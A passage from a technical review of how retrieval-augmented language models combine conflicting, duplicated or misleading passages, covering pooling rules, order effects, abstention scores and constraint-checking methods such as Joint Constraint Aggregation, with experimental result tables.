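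| Model | No passages | Ordinary retrieval | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-Large | 51.1% | 54.7% | 59.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 40.2% | 48.3% | 51.3% |

With Astute RAG, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer in about 80% of the cases where its answers with and without retrieved passages conflicted, compared with 52.6% for ordinary retrieval. These conflicts made up 19.2% of the questions, so the improvement accounts for about 5.3 points of the total 6.2-point gain. In a harder test where none of the passages helped, ordinary retrieval scored more than 50 points below answering without passages, while Astute RAG nearly matched it.

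The method used less than 5% more tokens than ordinary retrieval, partly because the written passage is short and often omitted (Claude wrote one for only 69% of the questions). Removing the source labels lowered accuracy only slightly, from 59.2% to 58.6%.

Astute RAG seems to require a capable model. With Mistral-Nemo, it did no better than a simpler method that switches between answering with and without passages, which scored 51.2%. All four models date from 2024. RAG-Stress cites Astute RAG but doesn't test it, so the method's effect on the misleading rates of newer systems such as GPT-5.6 is unknown.

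Treating the model's memory as one more source is also risky. If a false claim is common on the web, the model may have learned it there, and the passage it writes from memory will then agree with a false search result. The two look like independent confirmation, although both come from the same error. Step 3 can give the false answer more weight because of that agreement, and this is more likely when the misconception is widespread.

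## Combining passages that contradict or repeat one another

Passages can share mistakes with each other as well as with the model's memory. Suppose a search about the 1998 *Psycho* returns three web pages that wrongly name Alfred Hitchcock as the director, all copied from one fan site, and an unrelated interview that names Gus Van Sant. The fan site isn't very reliable. It is only three times as likely to name Hitchcock if he directed the film as it is if Van Sant did, so each copy favours Hitchcock by 3 to 1. The interview favours Van Sant by 8 to 1.

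Suppose the two answers are equally likely to begin with. If the four pages were independent, their ratios would multiply. The three copies would favour Hitchcock by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, and the interview would reduce this to 27 to 8, still in favour of the wrong answer. But the second and third copies add no evidence to the first, so the ratio of 3 should count only once, which makes the odds 8 to 3 for Van Sant.

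### Formulas for combining passages

Most systems put every passage into one prompt and compute p(a | q, d₁, …, dₙ), the probability of answer a given the question q and all n passages. The model can connect facts from different passages, but the developer has to rely on it to detect copied passages and assess how reliable each passage is. Other systems run the model on each passage separately and combine the results with an explicit rule.

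The simplest rule is voting, which counts the passages that support each answer:

V(a) = Σ_i 1[passage i supports a]

Voting assumes that the passages are equally reliable and that their errors are independent.

The RAG-Sequence formula given earlier, from the 2020 system by Lewis and colleagues, weights the probability each passage gives an answer by that passage's retrieval probability, then adds the results. This treats the passages as alternatives, as if exactly one were right to read and the retriever had estimated which. Agreement therefore can't raise an answer's total probability above the highest probability any single passage gives it. Two independent passages that each give an answer a probability of 0.9 still give it 0.9 together. The formula also treats a good match to the query as a sign that a passage is trustworthy, which is unsafe, as the fan site example shows.

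Log-odds pooling does let agreement accumulate. It adds the logarithms of the ratios from the opening example:

log-odds(a) = prior log-odds(a) + Σ_i log [p(d_i | a) / p(d_i | not a)]

Multiplying the passages' likelihood ratios is exact if the ratios are accurate and the passages are independent given the true answer. Starting from even odds, two passages that would each give an answer a probability of 0.9 together give it about 0.99.

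A language model usually supplies p(a | q, d_i) instead of these ratios, and that probability also reflects its stored knowledge. Adding the log-odds from n separate readings would count that knowledge n times, so the system has to subtract the closed-book log-odds n − 1 times. Without this correction, if a model gives Hitchcock odds of 2 to 1 with no passages, four irrelevant passages would raise those odds to 16 to 1.

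The three rules give these results for the four pages, with equal retrieval weights and even prior odds:

| Rule | Every copy counted | Copies counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Hitchcock, 3 votes to 1 | Tie, 1 vote each |
| RAG-Sequence sum | Hitchcock, 0.59 | Van Sant, 0.57 |
| Log-odds pooling | Hitchcock, 0.77 | Van Sant, 0.73 |

All three choose the wrong answer if they count every copy, and log-odds pooling is the most confident in it.

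Voting has another weakness, which *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) calls count-scale drift. The same number of votes can imply very different probabilities, depending on how many sources considered the answer. Suppose an answer has a prior probability of 0.2, and a source supports a true answer 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Each supporting source multiplies the odds by 4.5, and each source that considered the answer but didn't support it divides them by 8. The answer's probability is then 0.39 with two supporters out of three sources, but 0.001 with two out of six.

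This applies only when a passage's failure to mention an answer is evidence against that answer. An interview that never mentions the director isn't evidence against Van Sant, and many retrieved passages leave out the relevant fact in the same way. Wu also derived the log-odds repair but didn't deploy it, so the paper's measurements come from a system that used weighted voting.

### How much a repeated report is worth

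Many sources are neither copies nor fully independent. Two newspapers may both rely on a press release but check different parts of it. For measurements with normally distributed errors, k reports whose errors have correlation ρ are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 at full correlation.

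Under their model, even weak dependence between sources can change the answer in the opening example. If the three fan pages were separate reports, each right 75% of the time, they would outweigh the interview only if their correlation were below about 0.2.

Shao and colleagues then tested four commercial models on 2,976 invented problems, each with six reports from two sources. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how much they depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, treating three identical reports as worth 2.9 reports, while GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior probability.

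The researchers also told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were in fact independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction on all 744 problems. This discarded useful evidence and raised the mean squared distance between their answers and the exact probability by 0.044. Haiku's error rose by 0.030 with independent reports and fell by 0.030 with exact copies.

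A rule to count each source once works for copied passages, but it can worsen the answers of a model that already handles dependence between sources well. The comparison between models is less clear because Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning turned off. Real search results also don't come with a stated correlation between sources.

### Whether models notice a shared source

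Models often give too much weight to repetition in ordinary web text. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web passages on both sides. For 200 of the questions, the model received up to ten passages that opposed its closed-book answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. The table gives the share of questions on which the model changed its answer.

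| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

When an answer changed, it took fewer different documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). Paraphrases were more effective only in larger numbers. Part of that advantage may come from their wording, since a language model wrote them, while the different documents were raw web text, most of it rated as weak evidence. Repetition also had less effect when the prompt already contained one passage from each side.

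Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "Yes" by less than half a percentage point, and concludes that it doesn't help. But increases on some questions could have cancelled decreases on others, and Naphade prompted the model to reason only after giving an initial answer.

Models seem to discount exact copies more easily. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models gave exact repetitions much less weight than their response to a single message would predict. Search results more often contain reworded copies, and several passages about the same near-miss answer can also make a model more likely to choose it.

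A model may recognise that two reports come from the same study and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested GPT-5.5 on medical claims, including one that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. They gave the model a report from a trial called STRIVE and asked which of two further reports came from a different trial. It correctly chose the one from the ARISE trial in all ten calls. But when they added a later STRIVE analysis and asked the model to assess the evidence in separate calls, it marked that analysis as independent corroboration in all five.

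The same happened with the two other treatments in the original test. On two later topics, GPT-5.5 made this error in four in five calls. Labelling the reports by study and telling the model to combine them by trial eliminated the error, and the model still gave credit to the independent trial. The evidence covers only five topics, because repeated calls with the same text are not separate cases.

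Smaller models may judge a claim by the number of reports even when a note explains that the reports share a source. Llama 3.2 and phi4 did this with news claims in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026). A table of each report's origin worked better than an instruction for Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, but neither helped phi4.

The other approach is to remove copies before the model reads them. In that study, a text-similarity detector never recognised an article as a copy if a language model had rewritten it. Checking whether each report added new names or quotations worked better. It reduced the share of reworded false claims the judge accepted from 67% to between 14% and 41%, depending on the test. But this check recognised only 17% of ordinary news articles derived from a shared source. Removing copies also lowered the share of true claims that Llama 3.2 accepted by 10 percentage points,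 because repetition had been persuading it of those too.

### Contradictory health pages

Han and colleagues used their paired health pages, one correct and one incorrect for each question, to test how models answer when two passages contradict each other. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered 920 yes-or-no questions under five conditions. The table gives the average results on the measures defined earlier.

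| Evidence in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.665 | 0.151 | 0.157 |
| Correct page | 0.916 | 0.813 | 0.057 | 0.068 |
| Incorrect page | 0.425 | 0.477 | 0.456 | 0.474 |
| Both, correct page first | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.084 | 0.134 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.168 | 0.230 |

Accuracy with both pages was the same as with no pages when the correct page came first, but 11 points lower when the incorrect page came first. With only the incorrect page, AUROC fell below 0.5, so the models' confidence no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

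Adding the incorrect page to a prompt that contained the correct one lowered average confidence by only 0.05 to 0.06. On the question "Can exercise lower cholesterol?", Qwen3-8B answered yes when the correct page came first and no when the incorrect page came first, giving its answer a probability of almost 1 both times.

The effect of order varied between models:

| Model | Accuracy gained with correct page first (points) | Answers that changed with order |
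|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 25.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 7.2 | 16.5% |
| Phi-4 | 19.3 | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7 | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.1 | 11.4% |

Each question has only two possible answers, so every change turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. For Qwen3-8B, nearly all the changes were towards the answer supported by whichever page came first. Llama-3.1-8B was less consistent. When the correct page moved to the front, about 17% of its answers became right and 8% became wrong. Qwen3.5-9B had no statistically significant preference for either order, but reordering the pages still changed one in nine of its answers.

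These results may not apply to stronger systems. The models had to answer YES or NO immediately, with reasoning mode off, and were prompted to answer from the supplied text. In RAG-Stress, a similar instruction made models more likely to adopt false claims.

### An abstention score for conflicting evidence

Since confidence was a poor guide, Han and colleagues built a score to decide which questions a model should answer:

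s = (1 − α) · c − α · r

Here c is the model's confidence and r is a detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is confidently wrong. They set α to 0.5. Suppose a first answer has confidence 0.95 and risk 0.60, and a second has confidence 0.80 and risk 0.10. Their scores are 0.475 − 0.300 = 0.175 and 0.400 − 0.050 = 0.350. Ranking by confidence would keep the first answer, but ranking by this score keeps the second.

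The detector is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Its inputs are the model's uncertainty and numerical representations of the question and pages. It learns from labelled examples in which the model was wrong with confidence above 0.7.

The researchers tested the score in the two hardest conditions, with targets of answering 75%, 50% or 25% of the questions. The table shows accuracy on the questions answered.

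| Evidence | Target coverage | Confidence alone | Combined score | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect page | 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 7.2 |
| Incorrect page | 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 20.4 |
| Incorrect page | 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% | 33.4 |
| Both, incorrect first | 75% | 75.9% | 79.6% | 3.6 |
| Both, incorrect first | 50% | 77.6% | 88.0% | 10.4 |
| Both, incorrect first | 25% | 79.7% | 94.1% | 14.4 |

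The comparison at the lowest coverage isn't quite even. Many answers had the same very high confidence, so the confidence-only method couldn't limit itself to 25% of the questions. It answered about 39% in the first condition and 40% in the second, while the combined-score method answered 22% and 25%.

A larger problem is that each condition had its own detector, trained on labelled examples from that condition. A system in use has no information about whether its only page is the incorrect one. In the incorrect-page condition, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.718, against 0.478 for confidence. An alternative trained on drops in confidence instead of actual errors reached only 0.460. Both were trained and tested on inputs from the same condition, so the study doesn't show how a detector trained on one kind of evidence would perform on another.

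### Six kinds of conflict

Not every disagreement calls for choosing one side. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, assembled 5,781 examples of six kinds:

| Kind of conflict | How the passages differ | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Some are false | Find the right answer |
| Inferential | Their reasoning leads to different conclusions | Find the right answer |
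| Temporal | Each is true at a different time | Find the right answer |
| Perspective | They take opposing views | Present all the views |
| Granularity | They answer at different levels of detail | Combine the levels |
| Ambiguity | They describe different things with the same name | Cover each one |

None of the seven models tested did well on the first three kinds. GPT-5 scored 43.6% on inferential conflicts, 61.5% on misinformation and 68.0% on temporal conflicts. Even a careful reader could not answer some of the misinformation questions without outside knowledge. In one, about whether activating a certain enzyme reduces lung scarring in mice, the evidence consists of one true research finding and two invented ones in the same style, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer.

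Recognising the conflict doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. A simple classifier could usually detect from a model's internal state whether the passages it was given conflicted, and the models in Naphade's study flagged contradictions about 90% of the time.

Yang and colleagues instead emphasise that models favour earlier passages. They estimated each passage's contribution to a summary by measuring how much it raised the probability of the summary's text, averaged over all combinations of the other passages. All seven models favoured the first passage. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first passage supplied 69.0% of the total in ambiguity conflicts, which had about three passages each. It supplied 38.4% in granularity conflicts and 35.0% in perspective conflicts, where an equal share would be roughly 20%.

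Shuffling the passages didn't help. Whichever one came first still contributed the most, as expected if the model favors the first position, because every order has a first passage. Averaging answers over several orders, as is done with multiple-choice options, might cancel some of this preference, but the study didn't test that.

Its remedy is to adjust the model's internal state. For a sample of questions, the researchers recorded the state at each layer after the model read all the passages together, and again after it read each passage alone. If c̄ is the average combined state and μ̄ is the average of the single-passage states, the steering direction is

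u = (μ̄ − c̄) / ‖μ̄ − c̄‖

where the denominator scales the direction to length 1. The system adds u to the model's state as it generates each token. The table compares this with a more general method that increases the model's reliance on its context. Figures are percentages correct.

| Model and method | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
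| With general context steering | 34.2 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| With position steering | 37.0 | 35.4 | 38.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.7 | 51.8 | 63.2 |
| With general context steering | 42.1 | 52.6 | 65.5 |
| With position steering | 45.7 | 56.0 | 64.1 |

Position steering improved accuracy in every case, and Llama's summaries also drew more evenly on their passages. But on Llama, the general method achieved more than half of position steering's accuracy gain for each kind of conflict, so much of the improvement may come from using the passages more, regardless of their order. Both methods need access to the model's internal state, and the researchers tested steering only on these two models.

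### Keeping the conflict visible

Evidential methods record how much the passages disagree before the model writes its answer. In EvidentialRAG, which Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, introduced, a small model reads each passage and gives every candidate answer j an evidence score e_j. With M candidates, the belief in each answer and the remaining uncertainty are

b_j = e_j / (M + Σe)  and  u = M / (M + Σe)

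An irrelevant passage scores zero for every candidate, so its uncertainty is 1. With two candidates, a passage that scores 6 for Van Sant and 0 for Hitchcock gives a belief of 6/8 = 0.75 in Van Sant and leaves 0.25 uncertain.

Suppose a second passage gives Hitchcock the same belief, 0.75. The conflict K is the product of the two incompatible beliefs, 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The classical rule from Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining partial beliefs, discards this conflict and rescales what is left. Each answer gets 0.43 and the uncertainty is 0.14, so two passages that contradict each other would leave less uncertainty than either one alone. *BayesRAG* (2026) uses this kind of rescaling but sets the likelihood to zero when the conflict exceeds a threshold.

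EvidentialRAG transfers a share λ of the conflict into the uncertainty:

U = u₁ · u₂ + λ · K

With the study's setting of λ = 0.6, U is 0.0625 + 0.3375 = 0.40. The two answers split the remaining 0.60 in proportion to their support that isn't in conflict, so each gets 0.30. The system answers directly if U is below 0.35, describes the disagreement if U is between 0.35 and 0.65, and otherwise abstains.

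Hossain and colleagues tested it with Llama 3 models from 2024 on questions with ambiguous or contradictory evidence. They compared it with Corrective RAG, which checks retrieval quality and tries to repair poor results.

| Measure | Plain retrieval | Corrective RAG | EvidentialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with unsupported or contradicted claims | 68.4% | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| Conflicts acknowledged appropriately | 12.1% | 35.2% | 51.2% |
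| Abstentions | 5.2% | 25.1% | 39.2% |
| ECE | 0.245 | 0.154 | 0.122 |

EvidentialRAG prompts the model to describe disagreements, and the measure of acknowledged conflicts gives credit for doing so. That measure doesn't show that the system found the right answer more often. The fall in unsupported claims is stronger evidence, though a system that abstains more has fewer chances to make them. Abstention can't be the whole explanation, because raising the two thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80 reduced abstentions to 28.4% and unsupported claims to 32.1%. The rule for combining evidence also mattered, since 45.6% of responses contained unsupported claims with the classical rule.

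The formula does not correct for duplicate passages, so a second copy of the Van Sant passage raises belief in that answer from 0.75 to 0.94 and reduces uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.06.

Order can also matter, because EvidentialRAG combines passages one at a time. For example, two passages might support Van Sant and one might support Hitchcock, each with a belief of 0.75. If the Hitchcock passage comes second, the final uncertainty is 0.24 and the system answers directly. If it comes last, the uncertainty is 0.44 and the system describes a disagreement.

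### Reading each passage alone

Reading passages separately prevents one from influencing how the model reads the next, and it shows which passage supports which answer. Wu recommends it when the number of sources varies widely, some sources are much more reliable than others, the system must show where its answer came from, and a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Wu considers a single prompt better for a few similar sources that don't conflict.

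There is little direct evidence that reading passages separately is enough to improve answers. EvidentialRAG reads them separately, but it also changes how the system combines them and when it abstains, so its results don't show how much separate reading contributes.

Separate readings also aren't fully independent when similar models produce them. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a study by Kohli in which nine language models from seven families judged whether one text followed from another. Because the models made similar errors, their nine verdicts were worth only about two independent votes. A single model that reads nine passages may also make the same mistake in several of them.

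One compromise is to give each reader some information about the other passages. *To Isolate or to Score?* (2026) includes a prompt for a checker that receives one document and a summary of the claims in the others. The checker tests whether the document agrees with the majority, so the three fan pages would pass and the interview would not.

Isolating passages does the most harm when no single passage contains the answer. In the earlier example, the two passages about Vince Vaughn's role identify the director of the 1998 *Psycho* only when read together. Neither favours any candidate when read alone, so log-odds pooling adds zero to zero and there are no votes to count. EvidentialRAG would assign each passage an uncertainty of 1 and abstain.

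In practice, EvidentialRAG did only slightly worse than Corrective RAG on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several connected facts. It scored 60.9 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, compared with 61.8 for Corrective RAG and 55.4 for plain retrieval. It abstained on only 5.2% of the questions, so its evaluator must have found support for an answer in individual passages most of the time, perhaps because the last passage in a chain often names the answer even though it doesn't establish the earlier links.

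*SupportChain* (2026) avoids much of this problem by combining whole chains of reasoning instead of single passages. Each chain answers a question step by step, quoting passages as it goes. A statistical model trained on as few as 100 questions estimates r, the chain's reliability, from features such as whether the quotes are exact. The support for an answer a is then

S(a) = 1 − Π (1 − r)

where the product runs over every chain that reached that answer. Two chains with reliability 0.3 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so a single chain with reliability 0.8 outweighs them, whereas voting would side with the pair. This formula, known as noisy-OR, also assumes that the chains fail independently. If two chains quote the same fan site, it counts the site's mistake twice.

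## Checking each candidate answer against the evidence and the question

Rules for pooling passages help when some passages are wrong, but they can't settle a question when every passage is true and several candidate answers have real support. Suppose someone asks who played Glinda in the original Broadway production of *Wicked*. A web search returns many pages about Ariana Grande, who played Glinda in the film, and fewer about Kristin Chenoweth, who played her on Broadway. Hsia, Lipton and Singh use this example in *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (October 2026). A model that picks the answer with the most support will answer Grande.

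Splitting the question into requirements shows what is wrong with that answer. The table also includes Idina Menzel, who played Elphaba on Broadway.

| Requirement | Kristin Chenoweth | Ariana Grande | Idina Menzel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed in *Wicked* | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Played Glinda | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| Was in the original Broadway cast | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |

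Grande and Menzel both nearly fit the question, but they fail different requirements. In other questions, the deciding requirement may be a date, a software version or a legal jurisdiction.

Search agents often choose answers that fit only part of the question. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examines 63 failures of a web-search agent on questions that identify one person, place or work through several obscure clues. In 33 of them, the agent gave no answer. In the other 30, it chose a candidate that fit only some of the clues, and it cited a source every time. A citation can therefore be accurate without showing that the answer fits every clue.

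### More passages about the wrong answer

Hsia and colleagues used three sets of questions to test whether extra passages about a near-miss cause the error. The first, AmbigQA, contains questions with several readings and an answer for each, so the answer to one reading can serve as a near-miss for another. The second also uses AmbigQA questions, but a model extracted the candidate answers from the retrieved pages. The third, SituatedQA, contains questions whose correct answer changes over time, and the near-misses are answers that were right at another date.

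For each question, the researchers kept the candidate answers and the neutral passages fixed and varied the ratio of passages supporting the correct answer to passages supporting the near-miss. The ratio ranged from 4:1 to 1:4 on the AmbigQA sets and from 2:1 to 1:2 on SituatedQA. The table shows how often Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, chose the near-miss at each extreme.

| Model | AmbigQA | AmbigQA, extracted candidates | SituatedQA |
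|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version, prompted to reason | 9.9% → 26.7% | 10.4% → 33.3% | 18.1% → 32.5% |
| Reasoning version | 3.6% → 17.3% | 2.1% → 20.1% | 9.2% → 20.3% |

The researchers tried five methods on each of the three sets, and the near-miss rate rose in all 15 combinations, by a factor of 1.4 to 9.7. The reasoning version had the largest factor, on the extracted candidates, but only because its rate started at 2.1%. That rate rose by 18 percentage points, while the ordinary version's rose by 23.

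Since the questions and candidates stayed the same, this is good evidence that the balance of passages affects the choice. The total amount of text varied between conditions, but adjusting for the number of supporting passages made little difference. The increase wasn't steady in six of the 15 combinations, where the rate dipped at some intermediate ratio.

### Joint Constraint Aggregation

Joint Constraint Aggregation, or JCA, makes the model apply the same requirements to every candidate. It has three steps:

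1. The model lists the requirements, working from the question alone.
2. It reads the passages and gives each candidate a verdict on each requirement (satisfied, violated or not stated), with a brief reason.
3. It reads all the verdicts and reasons together and chooses a candidate. It no longer has the passages in front of it.

Hsia and colleagues tested JCA on 2,018 questions, each with 20 web pages and a list of candidates that always included the correct answer. They counted a question as hard if more of its pages mentioned some near-miss than mentioned the correct answer. These are the accuracies for Llama 4 Scout, with all questions first and hard questions second:

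| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigQA, extracted candidates | SituatedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 84.2 / 75.9 | 84.5 / 79.3 | 62.9 / 47.5 |
| Reason step by step | 87.4 / 82.3 | 89.6 / 85.9 | 74.2 / 64.3 |
| Compare the candidates | 82.9 / 71.1 | 81.0 / 68.7 | 65.9 / 47.1 |
| Score each by entailment | 78.9 / 66.7 | 83.0 / 77.3 | 59.6 / 45.4 |
| JCA | 93.3 / 92.5 | 93.6 / 91.9 | 85.5 / 79.8 |

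JCA also scored highest with Qwen3-30B and Gemma 3 27B, on all three sets and on the hard questions in each. On the full sets, its lead over the best of the other four methods ranged from 2.0 points (Gemma on the extracted candidates) to 11.3 points (Llama on SituatedQA). Simply telling Llama to compare the candidates worked less well than telling it to reason step by step.

Two standard rerankers, which rate how well a passage matches a question and a candidate, scored only 33.0% and 41.5% on the hard AmbigQA questions when the system used each candidate's best passage. Most of these questions have only two or three candidates, so the rerankers probably did no better than guessing.

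JCA is still affected by which answer the passages favour. In the controlled experiment on AmbigQA, Qwen with JCA chose the near-miss 8.1% of the time when the passages favoured the correct answer and 16.0% when they favoured the near-miss. That increase is smaller than with step-by-step reasoning, but most differences between methods in this experiment were not statistically significant.

The test also leaves out errors that occur when the correct answer is missing from the candidates, which no method of choosing among them can fix. These errors are common. When Qwen extracted candidates from the web pages, they included the correct answer for only 68.6% of the questions for which it found any candidates.

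### Why adding up the verdicts is not enough

A simpler version of step 3 would give each candidate 1 point for a satisfied requirement, 0 for one not stated and −1 for a violation. With the verdicts in the *Wicked* table, Chenoweth gets 3 points and the other two get 1 each. But if the passages on Chenoweth said only that she performed in *Wicked*, without naming her role or the production, her total would fall to 1. She would then tie with Grande, even though Grande violates a requirement and Chenoweth doesn't.

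Hsia and colleagues compared this tally with two versions of the joint comparison, using the same set of verdicts from Llama 4 Scout:

| Rule for the final choice | AmbigQA | AmbigQA, extracted candidates | SituatedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | 85.3% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Joint comparison, verdicts only | 89.1% | 90.5% | 84.1% |
| Joint comparison, verdicts and reasons | 93.3% | 93.6% | 85.5% |

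The reasons can include details that the verdicts leave out. In one example, the question was which actress said "never mind" on *Saturday Night Live*. Gilda Radner and Emily Litella both met every requirement according to the verdicts, but the reasons included the fact that Litella is a character Radner played.

Nearly all of JCA's advantage over the tally came from questions where the correct answer did not lead the tally outright. JCA's accuracy was 32 to 36 points higher when the correct answer tied for first place, and 26 to 31 points higher when a wrong candidate had the highest tally. When the correct answer had a clear lead, JCA's accuracy was 0.5 to 3.2 points lower than the tally's.

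A clear lead for one candidate isn't enough reason to skip the final comparison. Skipping it is right only if the leader is the correct answer rather than a near-miss, and a system in use can't distinguish the two.

Some of JCA's advantage may come from knowledge stored in the model. If the model learned the Broadway cast in training, it can choose Chenoweth in step 3 whatever the verdicts are. Stored knowledge could matter most when the verdicts favour a wrong candidate, because the model then needs another basis for choosing the right one. All the comparison methods used passages, so the results don't show how many of these questions the models could have answered without them.

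### Separate steps and reasoning models

The three steps work much less well when the model carries them out in a single reply. These are the results for Qwen3-30B on the hard questions:

| Version and method | AmbigQA | AmbigQA, extracted candidates | SituatedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, step by step | 86.4% | 86.9% | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, JCA in one reply | 83.3% | 85.9% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary, JCA in separate steps | 93.5% | 95.5% | 81.1% |
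| Reasoning, step by step | 94.6% | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Reasoning, JCA in separate steps | 95.6% | 91.4% | 90.3% |

Across Qwen and Llama, doing all three steps in one reply lowered accuracy by 10 to 18 points on hard questions and by 4 to 10 on the full sets. But the model doesn't need a separate call for each candidate. When another variant kept the three steps separate but checked all the candidates together in step 2, overall accuracy for each of the three models was within a point of the original method.

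Hsia and colleagues didn't test why a single reply does worse. One plausible reason is that the passages stay in the prompt throughout. An answer suggested by the passages may influence which requirements the model lists, and the number of pages that mention Grande can still influence its final choice. With separate steps, the model writes the requirements before it sees any passages and chooses an answer after they are removed.

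With the reasoning version of Qwen, JCA's gain over step-by-step prompting shrank to between 1.0 and 2.9 points, and none of the differences was significant. A reasoning model may already check the requirements, and its higher starting accuracy leaves less to gain. JCA could still have a useful benefit, since the 95% interval on SituatedQA runs from −0.8 to 6.7 points. These results also come from only one reasoning model.

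Weaker models also gained more from organised evidence in a study of search agents. In *STEC*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each question and grouped the runs by final answer. The model summarised the supporting evidence, conflicting evidence and reasoning for each answer, then compared the summaries. This improved accuracy over reading the raw runs by 4.0 and 7.1 points for two models with 3 billion parameters, and by 0.7 and 1.0 points for two with 7 billion.

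### MedJudgeRAG

Seo and colleagues train a model to check the options in one reply. The model labels each option as supported, contradicted or insufficient, then applies the decision rule described earlier, which sets when it may use stored knowledge.

For each candidate answer, the model first lists the relevant documents, then explains what they show, and only then gives its verdict. If it can't cite any document, it must write "insufficient", regardless of what it learned about the subject in training.

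GPT-5.1 wrote the training examples by answering 5,500 questions from two medical exam datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA, without seeing the correct answers. It began each example with a knowledge graph, a list of medical entities in the documents and the relations between them, such as that knee pain in an active adolescent indicates Osgood-Schlatter disease. The researchers discarded examples that reached a wrong answer or broke the rules, which left 64.8%.

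They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 3,200 of these examples. At test time, the models usually did better when they skipped the graph and started with the verdicts, so the table uses that version. The fourth column shows an ablation that also removed the graph from the training examples.

| Model and test | Closed-book | Plain retrieval | Verdicts, no graph in training | MedJudgeRAG |
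|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MedQA | 60.6% | 49.9% | 62.3% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MedMCQA | 54.9% | 45.6% | 55.9% | 57.3% |
| Mistral 7B, MedQA | 52.6% | 50.6% | 55.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B, MedMCQA | 46.3% | 41.6% | 47.6% | 50.2% |

Plain retrieval made both models worse than answering from memory. With the same five documents per question, MedJudgeRAG beat both alternatives on both tests.

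Without the graph, the trained models were only 1.0 to 2.6 points better than the untrained models answering closed-book. Training on the graph seems to have added more than the verdicts did, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers tried five weights for the graph during training and reported the best, while the version without a graph had one setting. At a weight of 0.5, Llama scored 63.3% on MedQA and 55.8% on MedMCQA, almost the same as with no graph.

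The study's controls don't separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of fine-tuning. The closed-book and plain-retrieval models had no extra training, while MedJudgeRAG was fine-tuned on thousands of exam questions worked out by GPT-5.1, a much stronger model. That training could improve a model's medical reasoning, or teach it to ignore unhelpful documents, even if the verdicts were left out. Seo and colleagues state that the improvement doesn't come from added medical knowledge, but they didn't test this directly. A better control would fine-tune the same models on GPT-5.1's ordinary explanations, without verdicts, of the same questions and documents.

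The trained models followed the decision rule in more than 99.7% of replies, choosing the strategy that matched their verdicts. Their errors must therefore come mainly from wrong verdicts or faulty stored knowledge.

The rule also doesn't specify what to do when the model marks two options as supported. If the *Wicked* question were multiple-choice, a careless check could mark both Chenoweth and Grande as supported. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) describes a second check that could help. The system first turns each option into a claim and checks it against the passages. It then checks whether the claim answers the question, for example by giving the cause of an event rather than a later consequence.

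### Scoring each option by entailment

An older approach tests each candidate by textual entailment. A passage entails a statement if someone reading it would conclude that the statement is true. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, combined each question with a proposed answer to make a statement, such as "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place." A model then predicted whether the sentence containing the answer entailed that statement. In the Danson example, the sentence identified him as the actor playing Michael but didn't mention that Michael is the bad guy, so the model rejected a correct answer.

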